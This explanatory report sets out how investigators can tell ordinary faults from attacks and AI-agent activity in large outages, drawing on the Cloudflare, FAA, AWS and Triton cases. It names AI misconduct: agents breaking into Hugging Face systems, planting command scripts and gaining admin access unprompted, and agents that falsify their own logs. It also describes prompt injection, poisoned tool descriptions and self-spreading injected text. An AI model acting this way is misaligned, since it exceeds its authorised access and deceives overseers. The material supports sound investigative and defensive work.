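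At 11:05 UTC, staff had changed the permissions on a database that supplied a file to Cloudflare's machines. The file helped them distinguish automated visitors from people, and after the change some entries appeared in it twice. It doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that read it, causing the software to crash. Websites began returning errors about 15 minutes after the change.

Several things made the outage look like an attack. Cloudflare produced a new version of the file every five minutes, but the change had so far reached only part of the database, so each new file was good or bad depending on which part had produced it. As a result, the whole network kept recovering and failing again, which one would not expect from a simple internal fault. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, and some staff took this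 as a sign that an attacker was targeting both. There had also been a recent run of very large denial-of-service attacks.

The staff corrected the error by tracing the failures back through Cloudflare's own services to the oversized file. By 13:37 they were working on restoring an earlier version. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The strange rhythm turned out to be strong evidence for the real cause, since it matched the five-minute cycle and the gradual change to the database. But only someone who knew how the file was made could recognize this, and an outside investigator would have seen the rhythm without knowing what it matched.

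### The US outages of November 2026

The American outages of November 2026, which hit email, banks, air travel and the National Security Agency, also prompted fears of an attack. Officials' evidence against an attack was mostly that nobody had found one. According to Matishak, the FBI's Raia told Congress that the bureau's cyber teams had been involved in the investigations "from day one", which suggests that the teams had a chance to see records before those records disappeared. But outsiders can't easily assess this without knowing which records the teams examined.

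More is known about the FAA's nationwide ground stop, its order to keep departing flights on the ground. At about 3:30 in the afternoon of 13 November, radar and radio links became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Flights did not resume until 8:15 in the evening, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). The next day Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". NPR's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026) reports that the trouble started when a contractor updated old telecommunication lines.

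The FAA soon found that about 1,000 connection attempts had hit the network every four to five seconds, according to Scribner (2026) in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*. Investigators traced them to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised once L3Harris, the contractor that runs it, blocked traffic from both sites. In an account dated 15 November, the FAA said it had no indication of a cyberattack. But Ma (2026), in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*, reported the same day that Duffy suspected the router or its installation while remaining open to other explanations, and that the FBI was helping.

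Duffy was right to be cautious at that stage. Blocking the two sites showed where the flood came from but not why it had started, and an attacker who controlled the routers could have produced the same result. Two distant sites flooding the network at once might have looked coordinated. The simpler explanation was that both had recently received the same kind of device. But officials said that at least 68 earlier installations had caused no trouble, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (2026), so the device alone could not fully explain the flood.

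On 30 November L3Harris said that an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre, had set off a flood of messages. NPR reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a House committee a more detailed account on 1 December. He said that a technician had failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line that kept the router from configuring itself, and forced the installation through, which set off the flood on a backup copper line. On 2 December Duffy told senators that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data", according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026).

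The device's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, disputes that its product was at fault. It told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that the device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. Bedford's testimony partly reconciles the accounts. He called the failure a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment.

The accounts disagree about which part failed, and therefore about who should pay, but they all describe an installation that went wrong and flooded an old network. All of them explain the outage without an attacker. They also became more specific over time, as they should if investigators are getting closer to a cause. But the public explanation will depend heavily on parties with a stake in it until someone independent has examined L3Harris's network test logs. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide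 ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Duffy accused the company of not handing over those logs, which it denies. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate the contractor's work, including its testing and its monitoring of the network.

### Hurried patching and interacting agents

In public explanations of the November outages, AI came up mainly in connection with patching. Officials blamed a push to fix security flaws, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, links the strain to AI models that keep finding serious flaws in ageing systems.

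Even that indirect role is doubtful for the ground stop. The El Dorado router was part of a long programme to replace copper lines with fibre, and Burke quotes Bedford as saying the FAA had already completed 3,700 such conversions. No published account says the technician was rushing to close a security hole.

An outage caused by interacting agents would leave different records. The change record for a bad patch should show who wrote, approved and installed it. If an agent installed the patch, investigators need that agent's trace. To show that agents interacted, they would also need evidence that one agent's actions prompted another's, and that the resulting requests or changes helped bring down the service.

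Investigators could easily have mistaken the FAA's flood of 200 to 250 connection attempts a second for agents retrying failed requests. They could tell the difference because they followed the traffic to its source and found routers. If they had found agents' sandboxes instead, they would have had to ask the platforms for the traces, and could have settled the question only if the platforms had kept them.

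## What attack tools and hidden instructions show, and what their absence shows

While engineers check for ordinary faults, security staff search the failed systems for signs of an intruder. They look mainly for five things:

- Malicious code, meaning a program that damages data, stops a service or spies on its users.
- Traces of an exploit, such as a malformed request followed by a crash, or a program starting that nobody launched.
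- Persistence, which is anything that lets an intruder back in after a restart, such as an extra administrator account.
- A remote control channel, through which a machine collects commands from outside. It often appears in network records as small connections to the same address at regular intervals.
- Stolen credentials, which investigators may notice as valid logins from an unusual place or at an unusual hour.

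Any of these discoveries may be unrelated to the outage, since large networks often contain old infections. To blame malicious code, investigators need to show that it ran on the affected systems before they failed and that it could have caused that kind of failure.

### How much an empty search tells

How much investigators learn from finding nothing depends on how likely their search was to detect an attack. Suppose they initially put the chance of an attack at 20 percent. If their search would detect 95 percent of attacks and they find nothing, that chance falls to about 1 percent. If it would detect 60 percent, the chance falls to 9 percent, and if it would detect only 10 percent, the chance falls only to 18 percent.

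Nobody knows what share of attack traces investigators find in a real case. They can estimate it roughly by having a separate team plant harmless imitations of such traces on copies of the systems, then counting how many the searchers find.

The rate is likely to be low when intruders bring no tools of their own. Security staff call this living off the land, which NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) defines as using the tools already on a system instead of introducing malicious code. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued the full advisory, *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It attributes such intrusions to hackers working for China and Russia, among others.

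Intruders who use a system's built-in tools leave few of the conventional signs. Administrators use the same programs every day, and default log settings don't capture enough detail to tell the intruders from the administrators. Legitimate automated systems also perform so many powerful and odd-looking actions that analysts can't keep up with the alerts. CISA has teams that test government and other networks by breaking into them, often using only built-in tools, and it reports that the defenders rarely noticed. An investigator who already knows that something went wrong should do better than those defenders, but will be working from the same logs.

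A hijacked agent is an extreme case of the same problem. It has a valid login and acts through tools its principal gave it. The outsider steering it may never touch the victim's machines, so even a thorough search for the five signs could find nothing.

Intruders also delete evidence, so CISA advises companies to store logs separately, where nobody can alter them. Evidence sometimes disappears without anyone trying to destroy it.

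### How engineers missed the Triton malware

In June 2017 a safety controller at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Such controllers stop industrial equipment when they detect danger. Plant staff treated the shutdown as equipment trouble and resumed operation after a week. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), intruders had accidentally caused the shutdown with malicious code, later named Triton, that they had planted in the controller.

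Triton ran only in the controller's memory, so restarting the device removed it. It was also designed to reset the controller or overwrite itself with a dummy program if it failed to work properly. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) quotes Schneider Electric, which made the controller, as saying that the plant removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Removing the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could not have shown that the cause was a cyberattack.

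The accounts disagree about who made the wrong diagnosis. Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later attack, says that Schneider Electric blamed a mechanical failure. The company says it found no fault with the parts and returned them. If the company is right, the laboratory had found neither malicious code nor a defect, and the shutdown was still unexplained when the plant restarted.

Other parts of the plant's network held better evidence. According to Idaho National Laboratory's timeline, the intruders had used stolen administrator credentials to reach an engineering workstation around 29 May, a few days before the shutdown. Gutmanis says the plant's antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool, but he does not say when. A search of the network in June might well have found the intruders, whereas tests on the controller alone could not.

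The intruders kept their access for two more months. On 4 August six controllers shut down, and this time engineers searched more widely. They found machines sending unexplained signals out of the plant's office network, and investigators then found the Triton files. E&E News, which reconstructed the case in 2019, reports that the intruders deleted traces of their tools from the workstations once they realised they had been spotted. Investigators also found a lot of other malware and did not know where all of it had come from.

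The intruders wanted to control the safety equipment. Faulty code caused both shutdowns, which the intruders probably did not intend, since each risked exposing them. An investigator who asked in June who would want to stop the plant for a week might have found no plausible suspect and dismissed the idea of an attack.

### Finding attack tools without an attacker

The Triton attack left no tools where engineers first looked. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion found exploits, persistence mechanisms, a remote control channel and stolen credentials, even though no one had ordered an attack. OpenAI says one agent installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds.

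Before agents could write attack tools, an investigator who found them could assume that a person had built or obtained them. Custom tools also suggested a patient and well-funded team. Schneider Electric's head of cybersecurity judged that Triton, malware built for one model of controller, had "all the hallmarks of a nation-state attack". Both inferences are less reliable now. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, writing tools as they needed them.

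Attack tools that caused a failure still rule out an ordinary fault as the whole explanation, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people or agents were responsible. Dates can help, because agents cannot have written a tool that existed before they started running. They can, however, use tools that others left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key-forging code from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Investigators therefore have to trace a tool to whoever first made it and consider whether someone planted it to mislead them.

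### Payloads made of language

A payload is the part of an attack that does the harm, and when the target is an AI agent, it can be ordinary sentences. A language model receives its principal's instructions and everything else it reads as one stretch of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. In the calendar example, an outsider could exploit this in several ways.

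The simplest way to plant hidden instructions is prompt injection in the notes of a meeting invitation. Another is to poison a tool description, the plain-language text that tells an agent what a tool does and how to use it. Somebody who controls the calendar tool's description could add an instruction to send a copy of every booking to a certain address. An outsider could also put a false entry in shared memory, the notes or documents that agents consult across sessions. Fortuna's *When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026) points out that one such document can influence an agent repeatedly while leaving little trace in conventional logs.

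Agents may also pass hidden instructions to one another. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that *prompt injection* between agents is hard to filter because agents usually trust each other's messages, and nobody checks those messages as they would a stranger's email. Reid and colleagues observe that when the instructions come from another organisation's agent, the receiving organisation cannot see the route they took.

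*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such text spreads between agents running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, on an isolated network with default settings. The researchers combined three ways of delivering the text with three payloads and tried each combination 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent saved the text in its own configuration, carried out the payload after a restart and then passed the text on. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40 to 84 percent depending on the model.

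In a further test, the researchers let the text spread through a chain of up to five agents. It reached an average of 4.8 agents when they recommended an infected add-on package to one another, but only 3.0 when they had to write the text out themselves, because their rewording weakened it. Investigators who search for the exact original sentence may also miss these reworded copies.

In the study, once an agent had saved the text, it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked, so configuration files may preserve evidence that is no longer in memory. Some agents also passed the text on without carrying out the payload. Investigators who examine only the agents that did damage would miss these carriers.

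In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied text that spreads by persuasion. In one experiment, they gave one agent in a team of six a belief and the urge to spread it. In another, they passed messages along chains of up to ten encounters, wiping each agent's working context between sessions. The text could keep spreading even when its content changed a great deal. One message began by promoting American dominance, but late in the chain it had become a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. Someone who found only the late version could not have guessed the original purpose.

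These experiments show what can happen when conditions favour the attacker. Zhang and colleagues planted the first infection themselves and tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenClaw's isolation feature, which is off by default, stopped their attack completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, they found several attempts to spread self-copying text, but none was very successful. Investigators should consider self-spreading text after an outage, but they have little reason to expect to find it.

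Papadopoulos and colleagues think such text could arise without anyone designing it, and something similar had already happened at OpenAI. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the company's package store asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and they went on to write their own. Because each note addressed its request to any agent that read it, an investigator could easily have mistaken one for an outsider's prompt injection.

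### Why malware scanners miss these payloads

A conventional malware scanner compares files with patterns from known malicious code. A malicious instruction written in English matches none of these patterns, and an attacker can phrase the same instruction in many ways. Companies have therefore built scanners for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability.

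Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner, in its default configuration, flagged 91 percent of the malicious skills and 55 percent of the harmless ones. It was only about 1.7 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one, so a flag from it is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. The researchers' own system also ran each skill in a sandbox and had a language model assess the results. It flagged 68 of the malicious skills and five of the harmless ones, which made it about ten times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one. It still missed 12 malicious skills, and the researchers warn that a skill may be malicious even if it does nothing wrong in a test run.

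Scanners do far worse when the instructions are in a picture. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) describes a test of five scanners on 36 skills with malicious instructions hidden in teaching images. The best scanner flagged four of the skills (11.1 percent), and most of the alerts were about material also in the clean versions. An investigator who reports that a scanner found nothing should therefore say which file types it could read.

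### Searching what the agents read

Investigators need to search everything the agents read before they acted, including messages, web pages, images, tool descriptions and saved notes, as well as look for malicious code. They also need a record of where each item came from and how it reached the agent.

Investigators can start the search from the harmful action and work backwards. If the builder's agent cancelled every booking at noon, they look in its trace for anything that could have prompted it to do so. If they find a message from the architect's agent, they look for what prompted that agent to send it. They continue until they reach an outsider, an agent that started the chain itself, or a gap in the records. They should search by meaning as well as exact wording, since agents rephrase what they pass on.

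*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of how text travelled and of which agent or tool called which. The two can differ when an agent that coordinates others follows a hostile instruction and calls a second agent to do the damage. The second agent never sees the instruction, which it would have refused, so someone who searched only its inputs would find a normal request from a trusted agent.

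Investigators need to check the agent's own account against other records. Fortuna warns that an agent that can write to its own logs can also falsify them if someone instructs it to. Even a trace that has not been falsified can mislead investigators. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent's statement that it refused to send out passwords does not show that anyone asked it to send them. Investigators have to find the request in something the agent read.

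To show that a suspicious instruction was part of an attack, investigators have to establish that the agent read it before acting, that the agent acted because of it, and that whoever wrote it meant to steer other people's agents. For example, a travel company's help page might advise customers to submit a booking again if it fails. Thousands of agents could follow that advice during a slowdown and bring the booking service down. Their traces would all contain the same outside instruction, even though its author was only trying to help. An instruction is more suspicious if someone has hidden it from human readers, or if it asks for something unrelated to the page it is on.

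If the platforms have kept all inputs to the agents involved, finding no hostile instruction in them is fairly good evidence against hijacking. The search can still miss a lie that contains no instruction, such as a false notice aimed at purchasing agents, which will look like ordinary news until someone checks whether it was true.

The table compares how well these findings separate the four explanations.

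| Finding | How strongly it separates the explanations | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, an exploit or persistence on the failed systems | Strong against an ordinary fault if it caused the failure; weak between agents acting unprompted, hijacked agents and an ordered attack | The code did not run before the failure, or could not have caused it |
| A remote control channel | Fairly strong against an ordinary fault; weak between the other three | The connections belong to legitimate software, or played no part in the failure |
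| Use of stolen credentials | Moderate against an ordinary fault; weak between the other three | The login was an authorised user's, or had no link to the failure |
| No attack tools after a search of only the failed machines | Very weak | Evidence of intrusion elsewhere in the network |
| No attack tools after a wide search with detailed logs | Moderate against a conventional attack; weak against hijacking | Misuse of built-in tools, deleted logs, or hostile text in an agent's inputs |
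| A hostile instruction from an outsider that an agent read and followed | Strong for hijacking; weak on whether the outsider wanted an outage | The agent would have done the same without it, or the author did not mean to steer it |
| Instructions spreading between agents, with no known origin | Moderate for agent involvement if they led to the failure; weak between emergent agent failure and hijacking | Proof that an outsider wrote the first version would point to hijacking; proof that an agent did so unprompted would point to emergent agent failure |
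| No hostile instruction in a complete record of inputs | Fairly strong against hijacking by instruction; weak against other attacks | Missing inputs, unread images, or a false statement that the agents acted on |

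## What the pattern of spread shows

Investigators can often learn the order in which services failed before reading any agent's trace. Monitoring systems record when each service began returning errors, and once those times are corrected to one clock, they show how the failure spread. Failures with different causes tend to spread differently. The pattern helps investigators work out how a failure travelled, but it is a poor guide to whether somebody started it deliberately.

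### How self-copying attacks grow

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used data from the Code Red worm of July 2001 to model how self-copying programs spread. In their model, *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected so far. *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start, when nearly all its targets are still clean. Later, some of its targets already have the worm, so it infects only *K* × (1 − *a*) new machines an hour. Multiplying this by the share of machines doing the infecting gives the rate at which *a* grows:

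*da/dt* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics. While *a* is small, the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. Growth is fastest when half the machines are infected, then slows as targets run out. For Code Red, *K* was about 1.8. At that rate, a worm needs about two and a half hours to get from 1 percent of its targets to half of them, and about the same time again to reach 99 percent.

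The growth curve helped to identify Code Red. An earlier version had a bug that made every copy try the same addresses, so infections grew slowly and linearly. When infections began to grow exponentially on 19 July, people suspected a new version, and analysis of the growth supported that suspicion before anyone had disassembled the program.

The Slammer worm of January 2003 was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. After about three minutes, growth fell below the logistic curve because the worm's own traffic had filled many of the networks it used. It still infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, at least 75,000 in all.

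The Slammer worm contained no code to damage anything. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), most of the disruption came from infected machines flooding their own networks. Staff at an affected company would first have noticed an overload and would have had to examine the traffic to find the worm.

A logistic curve is therefore a reason to look for something that copies itself, but it doesn't prove that anything did. An overload can also start slowly, speed up and level off once everything is down. And a worm may not follow the curve. Staniford and colleagues describe how a worm's author could give it a prepared list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely targets, which would let it skip the slow start.

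Hostile text that AI agents pass to one another might spread like a worm, but the experiments described earlier tracked it over too few steps to estimate *K*. Unlike Code Red, which chose its targets at random, agents exchange text through shared calendars, documents and message boards, so hostile text would probably spread quickly through one workspace and then stall.

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best real example of behaviour spreading through a large group of agents. But any agent could read OpenAI's message board, so one message could recruit many agents at once, and the number taking part would not have to follow the logistic equation.

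### How retries turn a small fault into an overload

An overload spreads along dependencies, the links between a service and the other services it needs. It can also spread between machines that do the same job. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its handbook for engineers, gives the example of two groups of servers that share the work. When one group fails, the other's load rises from 1,000 requests a second to 1,200, which is more than it can handle, so its servers start to crash too.

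Retries make this worse. Suppose a web page sends a request to a front-end server, which passes it to a back-end server, which queries a database. The page, the front end and the back end each make up to four attempts before stopping. If the database is down, the back end queries it four times and returns an error. The front end then resends the request until it has made four attempts, which brings the total to 16 database queries. The page also makes up to four attempts, so one click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries.

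That is the maximum, and the average stays low until the database is in serious trouble. If every attempt has the same chance of failing, the averages are:

| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts on the database per click |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 90 percent | 10 |
| 100 percent | 64 |

If agents retry each failed request until it succeeds, a database that fails half its requests receives twice its normal traffic. The extra load causes more failures, which bring still more traffic. A graph of total requests would show a sudden surge that could easily be mistaken for an attack, even though user activity had not increased. Investigators can check for this by counting how many separate tasks the requests belong to. If traffic is up thirtyfold and the number of tasks is normal, retries probably explain the surge.

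An AI agent can add another layer of retries. If it also makes four attempts at its task, the maximum rises from 64 to 256. The agent may also respond to a failure by trying something different, such as another page or supplier, which a log would not record as a retry. Investigators would need the agent's trace to see that the requests belonged to one task.

Google's engineers warn that in an emergency, people may mistake a high retry rate for a symptom when it is helping to cause the outage. They also think it unlikely that anyone will work out the whole chain of causes during a complicated outage, particularly when different teams own different parts of the system. In a cross-border outage, those parts would belong to different companies, making this even harder.

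### When an overload outlasts its trigger

Some overloaded services stay down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A trigger, such as a brief rush of customers, overloads the system. The overload then causes extra work, such as retries, which keeps the system overloaded.

To save money, companies often run systems in a state where this can happen. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database gets all 3,000, ten times what it can handle.

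Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports were too vague for them to be sure. Retries kept more than half of these failures going. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45 percent of the triggers, and a similar share of the incidents had more than one trigger. Engineers usually fixed the failures by cutting the load, but that isn't always enough, even after the trigger has gone. In one case at Twitter, they cut the load to more than 20 percent below its level before the trouble started, but requests kept failing at a growing rate, and the service recovered only after a restart.

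In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues explain how such a failure can arise from components that each work properly. Every component responds to a disturbance by trying to restore its own normal state, and in doing so disturbs another. In their simulation, a server could process 35 requests per time step and received 30, and a client program resent any request still unanswered after four steps. The system recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog kept growing even when new requests had fallen back to 30 per step.

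The agents in the calendar quarrel are in the same kind of loop, since each restores the state its principal wants and so undoes the other's. A metastable failure doesn't have to look like an overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

The trigger can be small and brief, and may be over by the time anyone investigates. If investigators find only the loop that kept the service down, they still have to determine whether a routine disturbance started it or somebody did so on purpose.

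### How two automated processes stopped Amazon's cloud services

When many services depend on one component, a fault in it can affect them all without spreading from one to another. A bad update affects each machine when it arrives, so the failures follow the company's rollout schedule. If a platform changes the model behind its agents, agents at unrelated firms may start making the same mistake on the same day. If a shared service stops, everyone using it fails at once.

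That happened on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Many customers and many of AWS's own services use DynamoDB, a database. Their computers find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. One AWS program creates plans for which addresses DynamoDB's name should lead to, and three copies of a second program put the plans into effect.

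That night one of the copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it finished installing that plan, another copy installed a much newer one. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its old one. The other copy had just begun deleting outdated plans, and it deleted the old plan while it was in use. That removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and the programs could not repair the record automatically.

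New connections to DynamoDB there began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the event lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them during the outage and had to register them again. There were so many that registrations expired before the system could finish, and it kept starting over. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and the description fits a metastable failure. The collapse ended after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some machines.

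Customers' connections began failing again at 5:30 a.m., almost three hours after DynamoDB had recovered. AWS was starting new servers faster than it could connect them to the network. Automatic checks removed some of these servers as faulty, then put them back when they passed. Someone who knew only that engineers had fixed the first problem could have mistaken this for an attacker returning by another route.

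The outage also affected users in other countries, which few customers could have predicted. For about an hour and a half, some users around the world could not log in to Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because a defect made it look up user groups in Northern Virginia. Investigators who relied on a map of intended dependencies would have had no innocent explanation for those failures.

This was an ordinary fault involving no AI agents, but it shows that automated processes can cause a long, widespread outage by interacting, even when each one works as designed. AWS could explain the outage because it controlled all the processes and had their records. If the processes had belonged to three companies, each company's records might have shown its own program working normally.

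### Comparing the order of failure with three lists

Investigators can start by listing all the affected services in the order they failed. They can then compare that order with a map of which services depend on which, a list of each agent platform's customers, and the targets an adversary would most want to hit.

If services failed soon after the services they depend on, the failure probably spread through an overload or a broken shared component. A service that failed before anything it depends on needs a separate explanation, and the trouble may have started there. The map of dependencies should come from records of actual traffic before the outage, because companies' diagrams tend to leave out connections like the one at Redshift.

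The platform comparison has to include firms that stayed up. Suppose 50 firms failed and 40 of them use agents from the same platform. If 80 percent of similar firms that kept working also use it, the overlap doesn't implicate the platform. If only 20 percent of them do, the platform's customers were much more likely to fail, and its agents deserve close attention. The agents still might not have caused the outage, because the platform's customers may also share a cloud provider. Investigators can check this by seeing whether the platform's customers that use a different provider also failed.

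Firms don't always know which outside agents are using their services. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studies ways to identify them from the timing of their traffic, the technical details of their connections and their behaviour in the browser. The name an agent's software gives is less reliable because it can be false. Agents that work inside a user's own browser may be harder to identify, since their requests may come from the same address as the user's. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes these agents from ones that run in the cloud.

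An attacker with a strategic aim might choose hospitals, banks and power companies, perhaps in one country, and leave easier targets alone. But failures at important services are weak evidence of such a choice. The Slammer worm picked addresses at random and still disrupted cash machines at Bank of America and an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Important services also depend on many others, and people quickly notice when an important service stops. Investigators can limit hindsight bias by having someone who hasn't seen the list of failures rank the possible targets by value. The evidence of deliberate choice is stronger if the failures hit valuable targets that share no supplier and spared less valuable ones running the same software.

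### Checking adaptation, pauses and triggers

Investigators should next look at what happened when defenders intervened. A worm with a fixed method will keep trying a port that defenders have blocked, whereas a human attacker or an AI agent may switch to another. The intruders at Hugging Face moved their control channels from place to place with no person directing them. Ordinary software also reroutes traffic around a blocked machine. Adaptation is therefore fairly good evidence against a simple fault when the new method required finding another weakness. It is weak evidence that a human was involved.

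Pausing agents is a more direct test. If a platform pauses its agents and the load on the failing service drops within seconds, the agents were probably producing much of that load. Pausing them in groups at random times makes the test more reliable, because a service may happen to recover just as all the agents are paused. If the load falls each time a group is paused and rises each time the group resumes, coincidence is unlikely. The test still can't show whether the agents were hijacked, because pausing stops hijacked agents too.

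Agents may have caused an outage even if pausing them doesn't end it. In a metastable failure, they may have created the initial overload, while ordinary software now keeps it going by retrying requests. Pausing the agents would then change little, just as reducing the load changed little at Twitter. Staff may have to clear queues and restart servers before they can see what difference the agents make.

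Investigators also need to look for a common trigger, such as an update, a price change or a news report, that reached all the affected agents shortly before their behaviour changed. Agents that never received it should have behaved normally. The lack of a shared outside trigger doesn't point to an attack, however, since one slow program was enough to cause an outage at AWS.

A proposed trigger must also have been large enough to cause the outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematical models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to this kind of failure. If a model of the failed service recovers easily from the proposed trigger, something else probably contributed. Investigators can later replay the incident with particular agents removed, if they have the agents' traces.

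### Separating a sudden crowd from an attack

A surge of traffic may be a flash crowd, meaning many legitimate users arriving at once, or a denial-of-service attack. *Flash Crowds and Denial of Service Attacks* (Jung, Krishnamurthy and Rabinovich, 2002) compared the two using server logs. The flash crowds came from a website that viewers used while watching a television show and one that published results of Chile's 1999 presidential election. The attacks were attempts to guess passwords at two sites and Code Red traffic at five.

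The clearest difference was whether visitors came from parts of the network that had visited the site before. Jung and colleagues grouped addresses that are close together on the network, for example because they belong to one internet provider. During the crowds, 43 percent of the groups visiting the television site and 83 percent of those visiting the election site had appeared earlier in the log. For Code Red, the share was between zero and 14 percent. Legitimate visitors also made fewer requests each when the site slowed down, because they had to wait for pages, while attacking machines kept to a steady rate.

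These results rest on little data. Only four Code Red logs could be used to compare groups, and each contained between 28 and 192 attack requests. Attackers also soon learned to be less obvious. *Botz-4-Sale* (Kandula, Katabi and colleagues, 2005) reported that attackers were increasingly using tens of thousands of hijacked machines to imitate a large crowd browsing. Kandula's *Surviving DDoS Attacks* describes hijacked machines that fetch files and run searches, so each request looks exactly like a real one.

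Researchers have recently moved from studying single requests to studying how each source behaves over time. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Tanchun*, examined five recorded attacks and found that individual attack connections were hard to distinguish from normal ones. The two were easier to tell apart when the researchers combined all the connections between one source and one server. But the measurements also varied within each kind of traffic. They differed by 34 percent on average between two samples of normal traffic taken a week apart, and by 227 percent between two attacks of different types.

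The researchers described each source in broad terms, such as how intense and how regular its activity was. Their detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on a measure that counts both false alarms and missed attacks. That is a good result for spotting attack traffic, but in an outage involving agents, legitimate agents' activity may also be intense and regular. The normal traffic in the comparison of recorded attacks dates from January 2024, before browsing agents were common.

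A crowd of agents doing legitimate work could fail all of Jung and colleagues' 2002 tests. If the agents run in a data centre that has never contacted the site, their addresses will be new. They may send requests at a steady rate set by their software, and thousands of them may request the same page. An investigator who applied the tests without allowing for this would probably mistake them for attackers. For these agents, the platform's record of who asked for each task is better evidence than the traffic pattern.

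### How much load AI crawlers and agents create

AI systems already produce more traffic than some websites can easily handle. Most of the published figures concern crawlers, many of which are simple programs, that collect pages for training models or for search. According to Cloudflare figures cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), requests from OpenAI's training crawler grew by 147 percent in the year to July 2025, and requests from one of Meta's crawlers grew by 843 percent. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default that month. This growth shows that sites are under more strain, but it does not show that crawlers have caused any particular outage.

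One event can prompt many AI assistants to fetch pages for their users at the same moment. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a study in which one question to an AI assistant could lead to 10 to 40 page fetches. A million people asking about the same breaking news could therefore cause 10 to 40 million fetches, though the number would be lower because assistants reuse some pages for 10 to 15 minutes.

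AI traffic also makes caches less effective. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites another experiment, in which the share of requests that a widely used caching system could not answer doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of the total. In Huang and colleagues' example, that change would send the database 600 requests a second, twice what it can handle. Total traffic would not increase, so investigators looking only at the number of visitors would see nothing unusual.

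Agents can also overload a service by making each request more demanding. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where agents substantially strain a service by causing a surge in either the number or the complexity of requests. If agents help people write much longer benefit appeals, for example, an office could fall behind even if the number of appeals stays the same.

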